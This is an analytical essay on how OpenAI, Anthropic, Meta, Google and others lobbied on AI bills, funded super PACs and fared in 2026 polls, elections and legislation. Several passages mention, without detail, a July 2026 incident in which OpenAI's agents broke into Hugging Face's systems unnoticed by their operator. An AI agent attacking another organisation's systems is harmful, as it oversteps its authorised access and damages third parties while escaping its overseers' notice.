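In 2024, OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules. In early 2025, President Trump's administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, OpenAI asked for a federal framework that would override state laws and be "purely voluntary". This is the strongest evidence in the record that OpenAI was trying to avoid regulation, because a company that opposes state bills on the grounds that the federal government should regulate ought to want binding federal rules.

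Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also asked the administration to override state AI laws, though Google wanted a national framework for frontier models in return. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it.

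In California, Wiener tried again with SB 53, which grew out of the report that experts wrote for the state after the veto (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill relied mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and did not require the audits in SB 1047. Anthropic supported it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had written to Newsom asking for rules consistent with federal guidelines, which it said would be fairer to startups and help the United States stay ahead of China.

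SB 53 is close to what Anthropic wanted in July 2024, except that it doesn't link a developer's liability to its safety plan. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law required little change from it, while making competitors publish one too. It is difficult to tell from this case whether Anthropic was worried about the danger or about rivals with lower standards, because the law would address both.

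#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. The RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by the Democrat Alex Bores, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final version drops the ban, limits fines for repeat violations to $3 million, and omits the yearly audits included in an early draft.

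OpenAI says it has supported the RAISE Act. Its public policy agenda describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as common frameworks for states to align around. That position fits the signed version of the RAISE Act better than the version legislators passed in June. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign against Bores.

### 2026: OpenAI changes direction

By mid-2026 OpenAI was supporting rules that it would probably have resisted two years earlier. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the company's plan, which its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage states to pass similar laws that could later become a national standard. It endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires a yearly outside audit. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, a frequent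 critic of the company, was pleasantly surprised.

That endorsement is decent evidence that OpenAI isn't simply trying to avoid regulation, because the audits will cost it money and could reveal embarrassing facts. Nor was the endorsement a response to the scandal over OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, since the Politico article had appeared by 14 July, before OpenAI discovered the attack. But OpenAI had also supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for the largest disasters. A company could want both audits and a liability shield because it dislikes open-ended lawsuits more than predictable inspections.

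In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 requiring developers to give prompt written notice when their models break into another organisation's systems and materially access, change or destroy something protected. An expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive. This requirement would be useful, but it would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI was slow to realise that the attackers were its own agents.

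#### Four endorsements in September

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's new position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national safety rules, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted governments to agree on when developers should slow down or stop. He wrote that the duties should apply only to the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier and should not become a way to restrict open-weight models or protect incumbents.

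Lehane also endorsed four California bills, which differ a good deal in what they would cost OpenAI.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Set registration and independence rules for AI auditors | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
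| AB 1864 | Make companies that produce synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards | The DNA companies |

Of the four bills, only SB 1119 would impose substantial direct duties on OpenAI, which was already adding protections for teenagers to ChatGPT. All four had passed the legislature by the time Lehane endorsed them, so OpenAI could only influence Newsom's decision. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them earlier and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's abilities.

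His essay is still a large change from the voluntary framework of 2025. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation might have made the same change once it expected mandatory rules, hoping to help write them, but the change could also be sincere if the company had just watched its agents attack another business.

#### The Frontier Act

The companies' conduct on the Frontier Act is harder to interpret. OpenAI began lobbying for a federal law before the bill was introduced. Semafor reported that Altman was on Capitol Hill promoting OpenAI's own blueprint the day after Trump signed his June executive order on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI had worked out how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger or choose assessors.

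An earlier draft of the Frontier Act included audits by government-licensed organisations, with penalties of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections from some in the industry that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. The sponsors kept outside assessments when they introduced the Act in July.

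Lehane wrote in September that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards. He did not name the Frontier Act or commit OpenAI to any of its provisions. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Both companies were asking for a federal law by then, but each could still object to the bill that legislators had introduced.

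### Positions and outcomes

| Measure | Company positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose systems as high-risk | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft against | Parliament chose lighter duties in June 2023 |
| California SB 1047 | Musk for; Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments; OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz against; Google against unless amended; Meta critical | Vetoed in September 2024 |
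| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | Meta and Andreessen Horowitz for; Anthropic against | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic for; OpenAI preferred consistent federal rules, later declared support | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | OpenAI for, by its own later account | Signed in December 2025 after amendments weakened it |
| Illinois SB 3444, the liability shield | OpenAI for; Anthropic against | Illinois adopted SB 315 instead |
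| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI for | Became law in 2026 |
| Four California bills | OpenAI for | Passed the legislature before OpenAI's endorsement |
| Frontier Act | OpenAI wanted a federal law but did not name this one; Anthropic circulated its own draft | In committee, with a revised version announced in November 2026 |

### Where the money went

Lobbying disclosures show how much companies spend, but not always which positions they argue for. A company could pay the same lobbyist to support audits and oppose liability. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. A narrower count by the campaign finance group Issue One, reported by Quartz, found that Meta, Alphabet,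 Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies spent $50 million in the first nine months of 2025.

Election spending is easier to interpret, because the two main groups disagreed openly about regulation.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, supports candidates who favour a single, light national approach to AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It borrowed its methods from the cryptocurrency industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that its advertisements would discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI. Meta planned to put $65 million into two super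 PACs of its own for state elections.

Two former members of Congress founded Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to the group in February 2026 and had given $40 million by September, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That was half of the $80 million Public First had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

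Anthropic's donations show that it wants stricter rules than its main rivals' backers do, but not how much it would sacrifice for them. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $40 million in about five and a half hours. The motive is also unclear, since a company might donate in support of stricter rules because it fears a catastrophe or because it expects the rules to burden its rivals more than itself.

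#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary in June. His opponents in the industry treated the race as a warning to other legislators. Think Big, a committee that received most of its money from Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

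Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry can buy a result, because his side spent more. The campaign against him showed other politicians that sponsoring an AI safety law could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But many OpenAI employees objected to it, and Brockman, who had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year, dropped a planned donation of another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, another donor, distanced himself from the group in October.

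Brockman's donations were personal, so they do not prove that OpenAI secretly opposed the RAISE Act. OpenAI could also support the Act while its president wanted one federal law to replace it. But a campaign to defeat the Act's author is hard to reconcile with support for the Act, and the employees who objected evidently agreed.

#### November's results

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
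| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Some of Leading the Future's winners may also disappoint its donors. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI regulation.

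Both groups mostly stayed out of competitive races in the general election. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. These figures are well below the groups' reported totals, perhaps because The Intercept counted only spending in federal records, and both networks also have nonprofit arms. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, also found that both groups had largely retreated after the primaries.

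Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants weak rules, like his, can therefore succeed by helping 41 senators block a bill. Public First needs enough support to pass one through both chambers and a president who will sign it.

### Which explanation fits which company?

Meta's record best fits a company trying to avoid regulation. It criticised SB 1047, wanted state laws overridden and funded its own political committees. Google's record is similar, but it asked for a national framework on frontier models and Demis Hassabis later proposed a standards body, which suggests that it would accept some rules. Andreessen Horowitz has consistently opposed strict rules on developers. It holds investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so we can't tell from its conduct whether it cares mainly about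 startups in general or about its own.

OpenAI's conduct up to 2025 also looks like an attempt to avoid regulation. It publicly asked for regulation, resisted the strictest parts of the EU's law, opposed SB 1047 and then requested a voluntary federal framework. Its support in 2026 for audits breaks that pattern and may be sincere. It could also be a sensible way to get one predictable set of rules before legislators write something harsher. The best test will be whether OpenAI supports a strong federal bill that preserves state laws and developers' liability.

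Anthropic has the best claim to sincerity, because it cautiously supported SB 1047 when its larger competitors would not, and opposed both the federal ban on state laws and the Illinois liability shield. But it also spent much of 2024 trying to weaken the state's power to act before a disaster, and the laws it has supported mostly require things it already does. Its support for those laws could also have a commercial motive. Anthropic's most important rivals are OpenAI and Google, so a law that exempts startups can still raise its rivals' costs. A waiting period before companies use new models to build their successors would test Anthropic's sincerity more, since leading companies would lose most from it.

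Musk's support for SB 1047 is consistent with both his long record of warnings about AI and xAI's position behind the leading companies, and a single post is not enough to tell which explains it.

Critics of regulatory capture most often say that companies use safety laws to shut out startups, but this is the explanation that fits the record least well. The large developers mostly fought SB 1047, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked legislators to exempt small companies. However, none of the measures in the table of positions would have required a licence or an official's approval before each release, which is the kind of rule that is hardest on new entrants. We don't know whether OpenAI would support the licensing agency Altman suggested, because no legislature has yet come close enough to creating one.

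## How have voters, legislators and governments responded?

No legislature has come close to creating a licensing agency for frontier AI, although large majorities of American voters have told pollsters since 2023 that they want AI to develop more slowly. The share who want it to stop depends on what alternatives the pollster offers.

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the speed of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast".

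People were just as worried before July's attack on Hugging Face, so the attack probably doesn't explain this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about right" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", a higher share than in September. The two questions differ too much to show that concern fell, but there is no sign that it rose. In 2023, 72% of voters in a YouGov poll of 1,001 people wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

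### Slow down or stop?

Polls find the most support for a moratorium when they offer no milder option. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) had found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But nearly three quarters of respondents to that survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have backed both.

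The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents had to choose between options that included a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, effectively a moratorium, and mandatory standards to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control.

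Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* by the South Korean journalist 최. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 30% wanted to pause powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, 47% wanted to slow it down for the same reason, 14% liked the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster.

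| Pollster and date | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

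Support for a halt falls by more than half when people can choose something milder. Most people who back a pause in a yes-or-no question are probably rejecting unregulated development, and the AI Policy Institute interprets its results the same way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Campaigners for a moratorium can fairly reply that the institute described its standards option as preventing extreme dangers, and respondents had no reason to doubt this. If nobody yet knows how to keep very capable models under control, 66% of voters chose an option that developers cannot deliver.

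#### Approval before release

Americans also support checking models before release. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76% of 2,000 adults surveyed said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them, while 12% said they should not. Demand Progress is a campaign group, and few people would say a company should not have to prove its product safe.

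The AI Policy Institute asked harder questions, since respondents had to choose between two options. Likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They preferred a formal process like the one for new drugs to a light-touch approach by 68% to 20%. Voters under 35 were less supportive, with only half wanting required review. Trump had signed the order that set up a voluntary scheme eight days before the poll began.

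These polls don't show how strict a law voters want. A "review" could mean that an official may refuse permission, or only that someone writes a report. Answers about superintelligence are even harder to interpret, because people tend to agree with any reasonable statement a pollster reads to them. In June, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

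### China, cost and company backing

Politicians who oppose a slowdown usually bring up China. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute presented the "better us than China" argument to voters in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten chose careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of China.

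In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% of respondents thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called that competition "extremely" or "very" important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Competition with China seems to be a real concern, but one that most voters rank below safety. They might rank it differently if a Chinese company took a clear lead.

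Support may weaken more when people expect to lose something themselves. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, but most people would not notice any loss from slower development. Support for data centres drops when poll questions mention higher household bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre nearby, but only 23% did if it added $5 a month to energy bills, and 12% if it added $50. A moratorium could also cost voters money, by lowering the value of shares in their pensions, or delay a treatment they need. Support for it might not stay at 68% if the question mentioned either possibility.

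The effect of company backing is harder to assess. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the headline results of the September poll. El Balad reports that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In June, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These answers suggest, but don't show, that an endorsement from OpenAI might lose a bill some votes. An experiment could test this by describing the same bill to two random groups and telling only one that the companies supported it.

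The nearest useful evidence comes from 1988, when Californians voted on five rival ballot measures to reform car insurance, some of them backed by insurers. Arthur Lupia found in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that voters who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like the best-informed voters. People can evidently use an industry's position as a guide, but it would be a poor one on frontier AI because Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, both part of the industry, want opposite things.

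### Data centres are a separate question

In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters could act on their worries about AI mostly by voting on data centres. Of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, 40 passed, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The one that failed was in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

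Advocates of AI regulation cite NBC's exit poll most often. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the same voters, 56% in total, as moved by "AI and data centers". Whichever description is closer to the poll's wording, someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

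Other surveys suggest that more people oppose data centres for practical reasons, such as utility bills, than out of distrust of AI. In August, 65% of 1,000 adults opposed a data centre in their community, according to a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, people cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

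Still, opposition to data centres overlaps with concern about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were against having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. The AI Policy Institute found that support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety rules. Those rules also included help for workers who lost their jobs, so the 19-point drop cannot all be attributed to concern about dangerous models.

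Some of the opposition to data centres is also weakly held. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) let people say they were neutral, 49% opposed a new data centre in their area, 21% supported it and 30% took no side. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican. Voters overall cared more about the economy, petrol prices and corruption than about data centres. The election gives legislators a strong reason to act on data centres and a weaker one to license frontier models.

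### Trump's answer and the White House Accord

Within days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected the call for pacing. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He fears losing the lead to China and, the Associated Press reports, sees AI as driving the American stock market.

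Sanders asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. His question is a version of the regulatory capture objection, and it is a decent reason to expect the companies' proposals to be too easy on them. But someone who accepts the objection could just as well want stricter rules than the companies have requested, as Sanders does.

On 29 September Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to Forbes and the Associated Press. El Balad adds that the companies would meet regularly to agree on best practices. The Accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit quoted Trump as calling it "morally binding".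 On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

The Accord could still improve safety at a company that had no outside auditor, but it would change little at Anthropic, which had already promised to bring in outside evaluators. It also doesn't solve the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for not slowing down alone, because a company that breaks its word faces no penalty. The Accord leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

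In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of respondents disapproved of how he was handling AI. But about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject, and only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A federal law is more likely than before, but still not likely. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favor. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than Democrats have.

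Neither of the two main bills had reached a vote of the full House or Senate by early December. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was introduced only in September. The Frontier Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Both bills will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Frontier Act may lose its bipartisan backing. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to her changes. Her changes would preserve stricter state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement. They respond to critics on the left, but the White House has wanted a national standard to replace state laws, so it would have less reason to sign the bill. Voters side with Trahan on state laws. In June,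 only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half wanted states to act until Congress did and another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely.

Newly elected members will push for more. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, campaigned for a pause on models as well as data centres. Scott Wiener of California will bring his interest in safety standards and whistleblowers to Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, plans another bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

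Some Republicans are interested too. Josh Hawley is working with the Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill to make companies liable when their AI agents hack others. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members, and one of its three leaders, Nathaniel Moran, is a Republican. The caucus plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and report to Congress on their causes.

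#### Who would be in charge?

Legislators have to decide who will write an AI law before they can settle what it should say. AI affects commerce, defence, intelligence and the courts, and each has its own committee. A select committee on AI could gather the expertise in one place, but the existing committees would lose influence and probably publicity.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out such a panel. Semafor then reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had supported a joint House-Senate committee, but Schumer has not said whether he does. Schumer has promised to investigate the Trump administration and Nvidia over chip sales to China, so hearings on that scandal may take much of the time a frontier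 AI bill would need.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, because the public is more engaged and states have begun passing laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their plans with the framework the White House published in March. The parts of that framework that are easiest to agree on, such as protecting children and keeping electricity prices down, have little to do with dangerous frontier models. A deal on those parts could leave the harder questions about frontier models for another year.

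### Other governments

The European Union has gone furthest among the large democracies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a dangerous model and fine one that refuses, but providers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

An amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed other parts of the Act, postponing the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Those duties concern AI in fields such as hiring and education, so the delay is not evidence that Europe has lost interest in controlling frontier models. But it shows that a legislature can pass strict rules before companies and officials are ready for them.

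Britain has no comparable law. Its government said in July 2024 that it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do so. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The government's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, but companies take part voluntarily.

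China already has something close to approval before release. Since 2023, companies have had to register most generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Officials check largely for forbidden political content, so the system provides little evidence about whether China would limit dangerous capabilities. But Chinese developers have remained competitive under it, which weakens the claim that any licensing system must destroy an AI industry.

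Despite Beijing's anger at Amodei's essay, the United States and China agreed in September to keep talking about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel might prevent one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, but neither government has promised to slow AI development.

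Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The Council is one of the few bodies that could in principle order a worldwide pause, because it can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

### Has the capture charge changed any votes?

The loudest critics alleging regulatory capture had usually taken their position on regulation before the companies asked for any. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, long before Amodei proposed pacing. Sacks called Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture that October, when the law in dispute required little more than published safety plans. Both men would very likely have opposed approval rules even if OpenAI and Anthropic opposed them too.

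The capture objection also seems to have had little influence on lawmakers' decisions. Senators voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, even though opponents of those laws had been warning about capture for two years. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out small developers, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it would crush them. No legislator seems to have dropped any of the main safety bills because AI companies had endorsed it, which would have been convincing evidence of the objection's influence.

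Most voters share the capture objection's suspicion of AI companies but still want outside oversight. About three quarters distrust AI executives, and 86% want independent standards for their companies. Elizabeth Warren reasoned the same way in December, arguing that Jensen Huang's conduct proved Nvidia could not police itself and that Congress therefore had to pass laws. Distrust of the industry is a weak argument for leaving it unregulated, unless people distrust the government more.

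The charge of regulatory capture has probably had more effect on the details of proposals. Bills now exempt small developers and try to keep evaluators independent, and Lehane took care to say that OpenAI's rules should not protect incumbents. The charge may also have hurt the companies' request for an antitrust waiver, since both the Trump administration and its critics suspected a cartel. But antitrust officials dislike exemptions for any industry, so they might have resisted this one even without the charge.
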